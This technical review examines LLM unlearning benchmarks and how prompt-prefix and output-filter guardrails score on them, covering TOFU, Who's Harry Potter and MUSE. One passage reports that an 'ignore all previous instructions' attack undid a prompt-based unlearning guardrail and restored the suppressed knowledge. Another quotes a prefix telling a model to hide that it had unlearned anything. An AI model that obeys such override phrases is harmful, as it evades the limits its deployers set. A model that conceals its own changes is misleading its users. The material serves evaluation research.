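# Prompting and Filtering Baselines as a Test of LLM Unlearning Benchmarks

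## What unlearning benchmarks measure, and how an unchanged model can test them

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that chosen training data or knowledge no longer influences it. This is hard for a large language model because training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well, and no single weight holds one person's address or the plot of one novel. Developers usually train the model a little further (fine-tuning) with an objective meant to make it forget, then ask it questions to see whether it still knows the material. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tried a much simpler method. They left the weights unchanged, put an instruction or a text filter around the model, and got scores comparable to those of fine-tuning on several standard tests.

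### Why people want data removed, and why retraining is the standard

Model providers receive deletion requests because privacy law gives people a "right to be forgotten", authors and newspapers have sued over copyrighted text, and contracts limit what companies may do with data (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026, *Position*). Safety is another reason for unlearning, since a model may hold knowledge that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network.

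How thorough unlearning must be depends on the case. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) think that for copyright it is normally enough for the model to stop reproducing the text, because verbatim output creates the legal exposure. They call this behavioural suppression, meaning that the knowledge stays in the model but no longer appears in its answers. For hazardous knowledge they require true forgetting, because a determined attacker may gain access to the weights.

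The cleanest way to remove data from a model is to delete it from the training set and retrain from scratch. The retrained model never saw the deleted data, so nothing in it can derive from that data. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes comparison with such a model as the "gold standard", but says it is typically infeasible for language models. Every deletion request would mean repeating most of the original training run, and outsiders often have no access to the training data.

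So most work aims at an approximation. Call the full training set D, the part to forget F (the forget set) and the remainder R (the retain set). Training involves chance, for instance in the order in which the model sees its data, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. For that reason the definition compares two distributions of models and not two individual ones. In the form that Yoon and colleagues give, unlearning succeeds if

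Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Here Θ′ is the model after unlearning and Θ_R is a model trained on R alone. L is the distribution of models that each procedure produces, Dist is a distance measure, and τ is the tolerance. If the two distributions are identical, the unlearning is exact.

One popular choice of distance comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation reveals about any single record. It requires, for every set S of possible outcomes, that

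Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ

and the same with Θ′ and Θ_R exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome may be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

The definition leaves open whether the distance is measured over the model's weights or over its behaviour, meaning the outputs it gives to some range of prompts under a fixed rule for choosing words. A filter around the original model fails if the distance is measured over weights, because the original weights are still there. It could in principle pass if the distance is measured over behaviour, provided that the filtered output is similar enough to what a retrained model would have written.

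Neither reading requires an unlearned model to fail every question about the forget set. A retrained model can guess, or can work out an answer from the data it was allowed to keep. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, a 2026 study of models that handle more than text, found that the retrained model still answered 77–85% of the forget questions because some answers followed from retained data. Pushing the score below that range moved a model further from the retrained model it was supposed to approximate.

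Authors also disagree about what "unlearning" means. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word for deleting the influence of a precisely specified dataset. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, accept a looser goal, that the model should no longer memorise the unwanted content but should keep everything else. They do so because the retrained reference usually doesn't exist for large models.

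### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a substitute for that missing comparison. In the *Position* paper, Thaker and colleagues break the typical one down into four components:

- a base model, sometimes with extra data for teaching it the material that it will later have to forget
- forget data and retain data, for use in the unlearning itself
- two sets of test questions, one about the forgotten material and one about what the model should still know
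- metrics that turn the answers into scores

TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors, has all four. It fine-tunes an open model, Llama-2-7B, on 4,000 question-and-answer pairs generated by GPT-4, 20 per author. The task is to remove what the model learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors and leave the rest intact. Because the authors are fictitious and appear only in the fine-tuning data, a retrained model takes little compute to produce by repeating the fine-tuning without the removed authors.

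Other benchmarks are less complete. WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Researchers commonly use it with Zephyr-7B, which was not fine-tuned on the forget data (*Forget What Comes Next*, 2026), so the model's knowledge comes from its general training. There is therefore no defined set of documents to leave out when retraining. Who's Harry Potter targets a book series, and MUSE targets news articles and books.

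The metrics differ in what they compare the model with. Output-failure metrics count a model as having forgotten if it fails to produce the reference answer to a test question. Retrain-referenced metrics, such as TOFU's forget quality and MUSE's PrivLeak, measure how closely the unlearned model resembles the retrained one. Yoon and colleagues judge that output failure is the most common signal of success in practice. They add that some later papers use TOFU but drop its retrained reference and only check whether the model still gives the old answer.

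The usual output-failure score for free text is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision, P, is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the model's answer. Recall, R (unrelated to the retain set), is the same length divided by the number of words in the reference answer. The F1 version combines them as 2PR / (P + R). If the reference is "The author was born in Accra" and the model answers "The author was born in Lagos", five of six words match in order, so the answer scores 5/6, or about 0.83, even though the city, the only part that matters, is wrong. The refusal "I can't help with that" scores 0 against the same reference.

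ROUGE-L measures overlap of wording, which is related to knowledge but isn't the same thing. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models on TOFU's forget data in varied formats, such as biographies and paraphrases, and 30 more on similar data without the target information. They then checked how well each metric told the two groups apart. ROUGE reached an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. This means that if you draw one model from each group at random, the one trained on the target information gets the higher score about 79% of the time. ROUGE is therefore usable as a rough signal but is a poor basis for certifying a deletion.

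Benchmarks of this design dominated the field by 2024. In *Position*, Thaker and colleagues reviewed the 72 papers from that year in a public list of unlearning research. They found that 82% evaluated with separate forget and retain questions, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP. Papers that tested on any of the five most popular forget sets received over 80% of the sample's citations. They acknowledge that the list may be biased, and the figures cover only 2024.

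The October 2025 survey by Qiu and colleagues reviews more than 180 papers. Its table of benchmarks lists 31 that used TOFU, 17 that used WMDP, 10 that used MUSE and 9 that used Who's Harry Potter. Allowing for overlap, 41 papers used TOFU or WMDP. That share is lower than the earlier 31%, but it isn't evidence of a decline, because the survey covers papers from as early as 2021, before either benchmark existed. The survey also doesn't update the 82% figure. For current use, there is only a qualitative judgement from *K-Bench* (2026), which names TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the three benchmarks that still dominate evaluation.

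### Editing the weights, or leaving them alone

Most methods that compete on these benchmarks edit the weights. Four of them recur in the comparisons with guardrails:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so that each step makes those texts less probable.
- Preference optimisation trains the model to favour a substitute reply, such as "I don't know", over the true answer.
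- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) pushes down the probability of the true answer without supplying a substitute, and uses a reference copy of the model to restrain how far the weights move.
- Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), in the account given by *DETER* (2026), steers the model's internal representations of the unwanted subject toward a random vector while preserving its representations of retained data.

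A guardrail is a prompt prefix, input filter or output filter added to a model without changing its weights. If a user asks, "Which school does Harry Potter attend?", the model without a guardrail would answer Hogwarts.

A prompt prefix is an instruction that the developer places before every question, hidden from the user. Thaker and colleagues wrote one for this subject that tells the model to answer about the books "as if you never knew about it". If the model complies, it replies that it doesn't know the series, but a model that follows instructions badly may still answer "Hogwarts".

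An input filter checks each question before it reaches the model. The filter can be a list of keywords, a second language model that answers yes or no, or a small trained classifier. If it flags a question, for example because the question contains the words "Harry Potter", the system can return a refusal without running the main model. The system can also add an instruction and pass the question on. The guardrail paper did this for WMDP, putting the words "Give a random incorrect answer" in front of each flagged question.

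An output filter lets the question reach the model, then checks the model's full reply. If the reply mentions the forbidden subject, such as Hogwarts, the filter replaces it with a stock refusal, and the user sees only the refusal. This works only when the reply contains enough to identify the subject. A multiple-choice answer such as the letter C does not, so Thaker and colleagues moved their WMDP filter to the input side.

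If any of these guardrails is removed, the same model answers "Hogwarts" again, without retraining or a sophisticated attack. Researchers still use guardrails as baselines. *ICCU* (2026), for example, uses the prompted filter and the trained classifier, and applies both to the incoming question.

### A control known to have removed nothing

Researchers first studied guardrails partly as low-compute alternatives to fine-tuning. Developers would want to know if a one-line instruction worked as well. But guardrails can also test the benchmarks themselves, and that use is more interesting here.

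When a weight-edited model stops answering questions about the forget set, the edit may have destroyed the knowledge or taught the model to withhold it, and normally nobody knows for certain which. A guardrail leaves the weights unchanged, so the model still has whatever it learned from the forget set. A guardrailed model can therefore serve as a control for testing a metric. If it passes, then a model can pass that metric without losing any knowledge, and a pass is not by itself evidence of removal.

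An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Forget and retain scores are ROUGE-L, and the gap is the difference between a model's forget score and the retrained model's.

| Model | Forget score (lower is "better") | Retain score (higher is better) | Gap to retrained model | Influence of forget data still in the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Retrained | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0 | No |
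| Weight-edited | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.23 | Unknown |
| Original with output filter | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.33 | Yes |

The filtered model ranks first on the forget and retain scores, although it still contains all the original knowledge. It has the lowest forget score, 0.02, and loses almost nothing on the retain questions. It ranks above even the retrained model, which was not trained on the forget set and scores 0.35 only because its wrong guesses share some wording with the right answers. The weight-edited model's score of 0.12 therefore doesn't establish by itself that the model has forgotten anything, because a filter can produce a score that low without removing any knowledge.

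The retain score exposes a model that refuses every question, which would get a perfect forget score but be useless. To do well on both scores, a guardrail has to distinguish forbidden questions from permitted ones. If a crude guardrail succeeds, that also shows the two sets of questions were easy to tell apart.

Measured by the gap to the retrained model, the filter does worse than the weight-edited model, because stock refusals don't resemble a retrained model's guesses. Detecting this difference is a real advantage of retrain-referenced metrics, but the difference is superficial. A guardrail that returned plausible wrong answers at the right rate could also bring its score close to 0.35. Thaker and colleagues concede that their output filters would fail TOFU's statistical comparison with the retrained model, "at least not without further engineering". So when a guardrail fails a metric,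 the cause may be the knowledge the model still has, or only the refusals.

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna and colleagues similarly test metrics on models that they know either have or lack the knowledge, and they require a faithful metric to score those that have it consistently higher. A guardrailed model adds a case where the model has the knowledge but the guardrail hides it from the user. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) warns that knowledge can also be hidden without a filter, because a model can satisfy output-level metrics while recoverable traces of the forget set remain in its internal representations.

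None of this shows that any particular weight-edited model has kept its knowledge, and researchers disagree about how much can be inferred about such models from the control.

### Who is asking, and with what access

Thaker and colleagues' comparison assumes that users only send and receive text through an interface, and that they are "honest but curious". Such a user may ask directly about the deleted material, but doesn't craft inputs to break the guardrail or adapt later questions to earlier answers. The company running the model may alter the question before it reaches the model, the model itself, or the answer before it reaches the user.

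They argue for restricting access in this way, at least where privacy is the concern. If the company has released the weights, anyone may hold a copy of the old model, and no later edit can recall it. Deletion then makes sense only for models that stay behind an interface, where the outputs are what matter. They grant that safety is different, since a developer who releases an improved model may still protect the people who switch to it.

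Later in 2024, the *Position* paper made a similarly mild assumption in its tests, that users ask ordinary questions in the benchmark's own language and subject area. Thaker and colleagues call this the weakest reasonable threat model. They also observe that most unlearning papers never state what kind of user their guarantee is meant to hold against.

Assuming query-only access seems fair when testing a benchmark, because a metric based only on answers to ordinary questions has the same limit. But Shankar and colleagues find that most published evaluations make this assumption, and argue that it understates the threat in most real deployments. Someone who knows the model's architecture and can train it further may be able to restore suppressed knowledge with a small amount of related data. Someone who has the weights of a guardrailed model can run it without the filter.

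## Who's Harry Potter: an instruction to forget, compared with fine-tuning

The earliest of the four benchmarks also has the simplest guardrail, a single instruction. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter novels without retraining it from scratch. Their fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, while Meta's original training took more than 184,000.

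### Training the model on neutral continuations

Gradient ascent did not work well, because most words in a novel have nothing to do with its plot. If you penalise the model for predicting "Harry" after "Hello. My name is", it unlearns how people introduce themselves. It also switches to "Hermione" if you penalise "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend. So Eldan and Russinovich tried to estimate what a model that had never been trained on the books would predict at each point, and trained Llama-2 to predict that.

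They began by training a copy of the model further on the books. This "reinforced" copy leans even more towards Harry Potter words, so a word whose score went up probably has something to do with the books. For each possible next word they computed

v_generic = v_baseline − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_baseline)

where v is the raw score that a model gives the word and α is 5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model scores "Ron" at 8 and "his" at 6.5 after "Harry went back to class and saw", and the reinforced copy scores them at 9 and 6.5. The generic score for "Ron" is 8 − 5 × 1 = 3, while "his" stays at 6.5 and becomes the new prediction.

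This fails when the original model already scores "Ron" so highly that extra training barely changes the score. "Who's Harry Potter" therefore uses GPT-4 to list about 1,500 distinctive expressions from the books, with a neutral substitute for each. For example, "Hogwarts" becomes "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" becomes "Skyball". The original model is run on the text with these substitutions, and its predictions serve as the baseline in the formula. The model is then fine-tuned on the real text, with the neutral predictions as the targets. After 120 steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" had dropped from 22% to zero.

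Who's Harry Potter tests its fine-tuned model on 300 prompts that GPT-4 wrote from random passages of the books. Many are unfinished sentences, such as one that breaks off as Snape teaches "the art of brewing". GPT-4 also grades the completions. A detail unique to the books counts five times as much as a typical theme, such as wizards, that the prompt had not hinted at. Lucky guesses and completions that show no familiarity score zero. Thaker and colleagues describe this measure as a familiarity score from 0 to 5.

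Eldan and Russinovich report that average familiarity fell from 0.290 to 0.040 after 20 steps of fine-tuning and to 0.007 after 120. They had no retrained model to compare with, so a lower score counts as better, even on prompts where a good guess would raise it. One prompt describes an owl bringing a boy an invitation to attend a school of something. Thaker and colleagues list GPT-4's continuation, "magic and wizardry", among its failures to unlearn, although the owl alone makes that a fair guess.

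The grading is also unreliable. Eldan and Russinovich found that GPT-4 made grading errors, so they inspected the final model's completions by hand. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) regraded the published model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* and found its familiarity score 77% below the original model's, whereas the earlier figures imply a drop of about 98%. Thaker and colleagues suggest that a slightly different version of the grading model may explain such discrepancies.

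### One instruction, five models

Thaker and colleagues wrote an instruction to make a model pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. It ends with the words "Don't tell anyone that you unlearned anything." They put it before all 300 prompts for five models, including GPT-4 and more than one size of Llama-2. They used the published scores for the fine-tuned models.

The instruction, only two sentences long, cut familiarity by half on Llama-2-7B, but 20 steps of fine-tuning cut it by 86%. The prompted 13B model scored better than the fine-tuned 7B model at 20 steps, and prompted GPT-4 scored better than every Llama-2 model, including the fine-tuned ones.

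In the sample answers, Llama-2 7B failed by exaggerating its ignorance and still revealing the answer. When a prompt described a potion that gives the drinker another person's appearance, it questioned whether it had ever heard of such a thing, then named Polyjuice Potion. GPT-4 usually apologised and said it had no information. The fine-tuned model tended to make something up, for example that Harry Potter is "a British actor, writer, and director". An apology and an invention get the same familiarity score as long as neither contains anything from the books.

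The larger models' wins are hard to attribute to prompting alone, because the fine-tuned scores all come from a 7B model and the winning prompts ran on larger ones. The experiment did not fine-tune the 13B model, which might have scored lower still. GPT-4 could not be fine-tuned, and it was also the grader, although a plain refusal is hard to misgrade. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compare the larger models directly with the smaller fine-tuned one. They draw the more modest conclusion that prompting gets stronger as models get better at following instructions. An earlier workshop version, *I'm not familiar with the name Harry Potter* (2024), described prompting results as "comparable to fine-tuning methods", but they were not comparable on the 7B model, the only one tested with both methods.

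The prompt was generic, whereas fine-tuning is always specific to the model, so a prefix written for each model might have done better.

Lynch and colleagues ran a similar test with two prompts. One told the model that it knew nothing about Harry Potter and should answer incorrectly. The other said that the user would be "extremely sad" if it showed any knowledge, because the user was hiding this from copyright lawyers. Prompting lowered Llama-2's familiarity with Harry Potter, but less than fine-tuning did, and it barely affected the fine-tuned model. Two groups therefore found that an instruction worked less well than fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B.

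But the familiarity score may favour the fine-tuned model. Lynch and colleagues argue that a high score requires words specific to Harry Potter, which the fine-tuning had trained the model to avoid. When they switched to trivia questions, most of the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original disappeared. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on short answers and only somewhat worse when choosing between A and B, which doesn't require writing any Harry Potter vocabulary. They didn't report how a prompted model does on the trivia, so it is unclear whether the instruction would still have done worse than fine-tuning there.

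### What the instruction did to other tasks

Thaker and colleagues also ran the prompted Llama-2-7B on four standard multiple-choice tests unrelated to the books. The table shows the original model's accuracy and how much each treatment changed it.

| Test | Original accuracy | Change after 120 steps of fine-tuning | Change with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-easy | 0.744 | −0.020 | −0.105 |
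| ARC-challenge | 0.440 | −0.026 | +0.015 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.338 | −0.010 | −0.002 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | −0.020 | −0.388 |

The first three contain school-level science questions. The prefix greatly reduced accuracy on only one benchmark, HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible of four endings to a short passage. Accuracy fell from 0.577 to 0.189, below the 0.25 or so expected from guessing. If the prefix had only made the answers more random, accuracy should have been near chance. More likely, it made the model assign higher probability to wrong endings. Thaker and colleagues read the drop as a sign that these models may be very sensitive to how a question is presented. The drop also means that a prefix can reduce accuracy even when nobody mentions Harry Potter, because it is added to every question.

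Fine-tuning appears to do almost no harm by comparison, but these tests cover subjects far from the books. Lynch and colleagues tested five related subjects and found that fine-tuning had reduced the model's familiarity with four of them, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films.

### A prefix and weight edits on the same model

In a later experiment, *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) removes the problem of model size by comparing a nearly identical prefix with weight edits on the same model, Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller but newer Llama model. The two forget tests are MUSE's set of 100 Harry Potter questions, scored by ROUGE-L, and a version of that set expanded to 500 for the paper. For each method tried in several variants, the table gives the variant with the best overall change. The overall change adds the falls on both forget tests to the changes on two tests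 of what the model should keep: a set of retain questions and MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge.

| Method | Forget, 100 questions | Retain | MMLU | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 32.13 | 84.29 | 61.46 | 0 |
| Unchanged model with prefix | 2.18 | 80.09 | 61.46 | 61.22 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 75.80 | 36.45 | 38.62 |
| NPO | 28.92 | 80.28 | 59.47 | 3.58 |
| FLAT (trains the model towards a refusal) | 0.47 | 58.33 | 58.92 | 42.51 |
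| DUET | 4.27 | 78.33 | 61.45 | 55.90 |

Here the instruction wins overall, on a model less than half the size of the one on which it lost in 2024. Gradient ascent and FLAT push the forget score lower but do worse on other measures. DUET, the best of the weight edits, copies the prompt's effect. Zhong and colleagues trained the model to give the same word scores without the prefix as it gave with the prefix.

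The result needs some discounting. Zhong and colleagues engineered the prefix carefully for this purpose, and a refusal scores close to zero on ROUGE-L, which is the ideal score on the forget questions. The MMLU score with the prefix equals the original to two decimals, which suggests that they didn't apply the prefix there. If so, the table wouldn't show the kind of damage seen on HellaSwag. Still, the 2024 result for Llama-2-7B evidently doesn't generalise to small models in general.

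The same experiment also shows directly that the prompted model still had the knowledge. When Zhong and colleagues added an instruction to ignore all previous instructions, the prompted model's score on the 500 questions rose from 4.52 to 37.62, close to the original model's 40.59 under the same attack. DUET's score rose only from 5.98 to 7.27. DUET is therefore harder to undo with this prompt, but the result doesn't show that the knowledge has gone from its weights.

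### Measuring the distance to a reference model

All the scores so far improve when a model says less about Harry Potter. *GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the unlearned model with a reference model. It fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and the older OPT-2.7B on 400 passages from the first book so that they would memorise the text, and used each model before fine-tuning as the reference. The score is a gap between the unlearned model and the reference that combines their differences in ROUGE-L and in BLEU, a measure of how many short runs of words two texts share. A gap of zero means that the unlearned model reproduces the book's wording exactly as much as the reference does.

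| Method | Gap on Llama-2-7B | Gap on OPT-2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 3.66 | 1.53 |
| Nine weight-editing methods | 0.20–0.53 | 1.26–2.73 |
| Prompt | 0.49 | 1.39 |
| Prompt with deliberately wrong examples | 2.56 | 1.01 |
| Output filter | 0.53 | 2.98 |
| GUARD | 0.14 | 0.63 |

On Llama-2-7B, the prompt and the filter both score within the weaker end of the range for the weight edits. On OPT-2.7B, the prompt beats eight of the nine edits, while the filter does far worse than the unmodified model. Small differences mean little, because Deng and colleagues took the figures for the weight edits from an earlier paper. They also assume that the filter catches every forbidden output, makes no mistakes and always answers "I'm not sure", so poor detection can't explain its bad score.

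This happens because the gap counts deviations in both directions. Let o be the original model's overlap with the book and r the reference's overlap. The original overlaps more than the reference does, so its gap is o − r. A refusal has an overlap of about 0, so its gap is about r. The refusal is therefore further from the reference whenever r is greater than o − r, which means whenever o is less than 2r.

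The table allows a rough check if we assume the gap simply adds the two differences. For OPT-2.7B, the filter's gap then puts r at about 2.98, and adding 1.53 puts o at about 4.5, well under twice r. Fine-tuning had raised the overlap only moderately, so a refusal ends up further below the reference than the original model was above it. For Llama-2-7B, r is about 0.53 and o about 4.2. The reference there shares so little wording with the book that a refusal scores close to it.

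Researchers disagree about whether overshooting is a fault. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) describes a similar test on another model. The test gives the model the first 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a Harry Potter passage, lets it continue, and measures the overlap with the real text. The paper treats scores below those of the model before fine-tuning as a sign of effective unlearning. By that standard, the filter on OPT-2.7B would be close to perfect. The standard seems reasonable for copyright, where the concern is that a model copies too much.

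The reference is itself imperfect because it is the ordinary pre-trained model, not one trained without the book. Eldan and Russinovich had shown that the chat version of Llama-2-7B knew the series in detail, so a gap of zero would mean that the model had returned to what it knew before the extra fine-tuning. GUARD, which blocks forbidden words while the model writes and leaves its weights unchanged, has the smallest gap on both models.

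## TOFU: a search for authors' names as an unlearning method

Unlike Who's Harry Potter, TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) has a retrained model for comparison, because its 200 authors are invented. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had in mind a private person whose name appears in a single Wikipedia article and who wants a language model to forget it. A plain text search for the invented authors' names is one of the best-performing guardrails on the benchmark.

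### People who exist only in the training data

In a trial run, GPT-4 invented the authors from a loose prompt, and many of their details were alike. Most were born in the 1970s, often in August, and their book titles often used the words "tides" and "shadows". For the final version, Maini and colleagues specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre, parents' occupations and other details in advance, and took words for the book titles from a list of real books.

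Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on all 4,000 question-and-answer pairs raised its ROUGE-L score on samples of those pairs from 0.36 to 0.98. The model can't have had any information about the authors before fine-tuning, so the 0.36 comes from shared wording alone.

The three forget sets cover 2, 10 and 20 authors, or 40, 200 and 400 questions. Other questions test whether the model keeps its knowledge of the remaining invented authors, real authors, and the world in general. Unlearning tends to damage these in that order. In one run, Maini and colleagues combined gradient ascent on 5% of the authors with ordinary training on the rest. ROUGE-L fell sharply for the other invented authors, less for real authors, and hardly at all for general facts.

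### How TOFU scores forgetting

A model can stop reciting an answer and still find it likelier than the alternatives. TOFU's truth ratio is meant to catch this. For each question q, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase ã of the correct answer and five wrong answers â in a similar form. One question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in. The paraphrase gives Historical Fiction, and a wrong answer gives Romance in the same sentence. The truth ratio is

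R_truth = [ (1/5) · Σ P(â | q)^(1/|â|) ] / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

P is the probability the model assigns to an answer a, and |a| is the answer's length in tokens. The exponent turns the probability into an average per token, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence the model saw.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fine-tuned model assigns a per-token probability of 0.60 to the paraphrase and 0.12 on average to the wrong answers. The truth ratio is 0.12/0.60 = 0.2, so the model rates the correct answer as much more likely. A model that was never trained on text about Carmen Montenegro might assign 0.30 and 0.27, for a ratio of 0.9.

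Forget quality compares these ratios with the retrained model's. Let F_U(x) be the share of forget questions on which the unlearned model's truth ratio is at most x, and F_R(x) the same share for the retrained model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for the widest gap between the two:

D = max over x of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|

Forget quality is the p-value of this test. It estimates how often a gap at least this wide would turn up by chance if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. With n questions for each model, the rule that Maini and colleagues use works out to

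p ≈ 2 · exp(−n · D²)

Suppose 24 of the unlearned model's 40 ratios lie below 0.6, compared with 12 of the retrained model's 40, and the gap is no wider at any other value. Then D is 24/40 − 12/40 = 0.3, and p is about 0.055. That is just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the test doesn't find a significant difference between the two models, and the unlearned model passes.

The p-value depends heavily on the number of questions. On the 5% set, which has 200 questions, the same gap of 0.3 gives a p-value of about 0.00000003. Forget quality therefore can't be compared between forget sets of different sizes, and a pass on 40 questions may only mean that the test had too little data to find a difference.

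The third score, model utility, covers what should remain. It takes the answer probability, the ROUGE-L recall and a rescaled truth ratio on each of the three retained subjects, which makes nine numbers between 0 and 1, and combines them in a harmonic mean:

MU = 9 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₉)

Model utility is a harmonic mean, so one low score reduces it much more than it would reduce an ordinary average. If eight of the nine scores are 0.9 and the other is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the model utility is 0.48.

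Maini and colleagues' own checks show that forget quality can err in both directions. They ran the test on the ordinary Llama-2-7B, which had not been trained on any of the authors and so should have passed every time. It passed on the 1% set (p = 0.165) but failed on the 5% set (p = 0.030) and the 10% set (p = 0.003). The retrained model had probably learned the style of TOFU's answers from the remaining authors, and the ordinary model hadn't. So a low forget quality doesn't prove that a model retains information about the authors it was meant to forget.

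Conversely, a model that produces gibberish can pass because it may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers. Maini and colleagues rely on model utility to expose such cases. This check is necessary, because when Deng and colleagues tested eight weight edits on the small model OPT-2.7B with the 1% set, the two with the highest forget quality, 0.165, both had a model utility of zero.

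### One prompt and four filters

Thaker and colleagues first tried a one-line instruction, as they had for Harry Potter, but it didn't change the model's answers at all. They don't explain why, but they mention that the fine-tuned model generally recited the original answers word for word. Training on exactly these questions may have made the model insensitive to an instruction placed in front of them.

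That isn't true of every prompt. Deng and colleagues used a longer one telling the model that the question involved sensitive content and that it should withhold the information. ROUGE-L on the forget questions fell from 0.99 to 0.59 on Llama-2-7B and from 0.96 to 0.11 on Phi-1.5, another small model, but rose slightly on OPT-2.7B. The retain scores match the unprompted model's to four decimals, so they evidently added the prompt only to forbidden questions, which a system would first have to recognise in practice.

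Thaker and colleagues then turned to output filters. They tried four:

- GPT-4, given the reply and the list of names and asked whether the reply contained information about any of these people
- Llama-2-7B without the TOFU fine-tuning, given the same question
- Llama-2-7B with a small classification layer on top, the only part that they trained
- a search of the reply for the authors' names

Each cell in the table gives the share of forget questions that the system refused, followed by the share of retain questions that it answered correctly. The last row comes from the same group's later *Position* paper, where the search covers both the question and the reply.

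| Filter | 2 authors (1%) | 10 authors (5%) | 20 authors (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.95 / 0.998 | 0.975 / 0.996 | 0.922 / 0.995 |
| Plain Llama-2-7B | 0.825 / 0.753 | 0.995 / 0.099 | 0.925 / 0.212 |
| Trained classifier | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.93 |
| Name search, reply only | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.94 / 1.0 | 0.92 / 1.0 |
| Name search, question and reply | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.997 / 1.0 |

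Three of the four original filters work well at every size. The fourth, plain Llama-2-7B, flags nearly everything once the list has ten names.

GPT-4 also wrote the dataset, so Thaker and colleagues are not surprised that it makes a good filter. But the prompt includes the list of names, so the task depends more on careful reading than on memory. Their practical worry seems more serious: a hospital with a model trained on patient records could hardly send every reply to an outside company for checking. The trained classifier avoids that problem and fits on a single graphics card.

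Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that these accuracies are not on the same scale as TOFU's model utility, but the accuracies still compare well with the results of the four weight-editing methods that Maini and colleagues tried. None of those methods reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the 1% set, and on the larger sets the models with high forget quality had become unusable.

### Why a list of names is enough

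The name search works so well because of how the dataset was made. Maini and colleagues prompted GPT-4 with the instruction "Make sure the author's full name appears in the question content." Most of the generated questions do contain the name. When one doesn't, as in a question that asks for the author born in Astana on a certain day, the name is usually the answer. Nearly every question-and-answer pair therefore contains the full name of exactly one author.

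The first version of the search missed replies that didn't repeat the name from the question. Once the search covered the question as well, it missed only one pair in the 10% set, because that pair gives only the author's last name. Questions about real authors and general facts never mention the invented names, so the filter doesn't affect them.

Real requests are unlikely to identify people so reliably by name. A user might ask what the father of a certain novelist from Astana did for a living, and the model might reply "He was a surgeon", so neither the question nor the answer would contain the novelist's name. Real people also share names, while TOFU's fictional authors apparently don't, judging by the perfect retain scores. Thaker and colleagues call string matching "unlikely to be an effective method for unlearning" in general. They later wrote questions about two authors, one forbidden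 and one permitted, which break the pattern the search depends on.

The name search also often makes the truth ratio undefined. The filter blocks any reply that contains a forbidden name, so the system returns such a reply with probability zero. Most of TOFU's paraphrased answers contain the name, so the ratio's denominator is zero. In the Carmen Montenegro example the wrong answers contain it too, so the ratio is 0/0. Forget quality can't be computed without truth ratios. Thaker and colleagues suggest offering the system a correct and an incorrect answer and recording which it picks, which would give a usable number even for a filtered model. They argue more generally that a metric should give a meaningful result for a guardrail this simple.

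### A ROUGE score of zero is too low

Deng and colleagues did measure a filter's forget quality when they tested GUARD. As with Harry Potter, they assumed perfect detection. They must have assigned some probability to the blocked answers, since the result differs from the unfiltered model's. These results from their tests are for Llama-2-7B on the 1% set and omit five of the eight weight edits.

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE-L, forget questions |
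|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0000045 | 0.624 | 0.985 |
| Retrained model | 1.0 | 0.627 | 0.408 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0068 | 0.599 | 0.482 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.0030 | 0.632 | 0.175 |
| FLAT | 0.0541 | 0.613 | 0.451 |
| Prompt | 0.0005 | 0.624 | 0.592 |
| Output filter | 0.0002 | 0.624 | 0.0 |
| GUARD | 0.1649 | 0.624 | 0.391 |

The output filter has a ROUGE-L score of zero on the forget questions and keeps the original model's full utility, so no method can beat it if lower ROUGE-L is better. But it has the worst forget quality of any method in the table.

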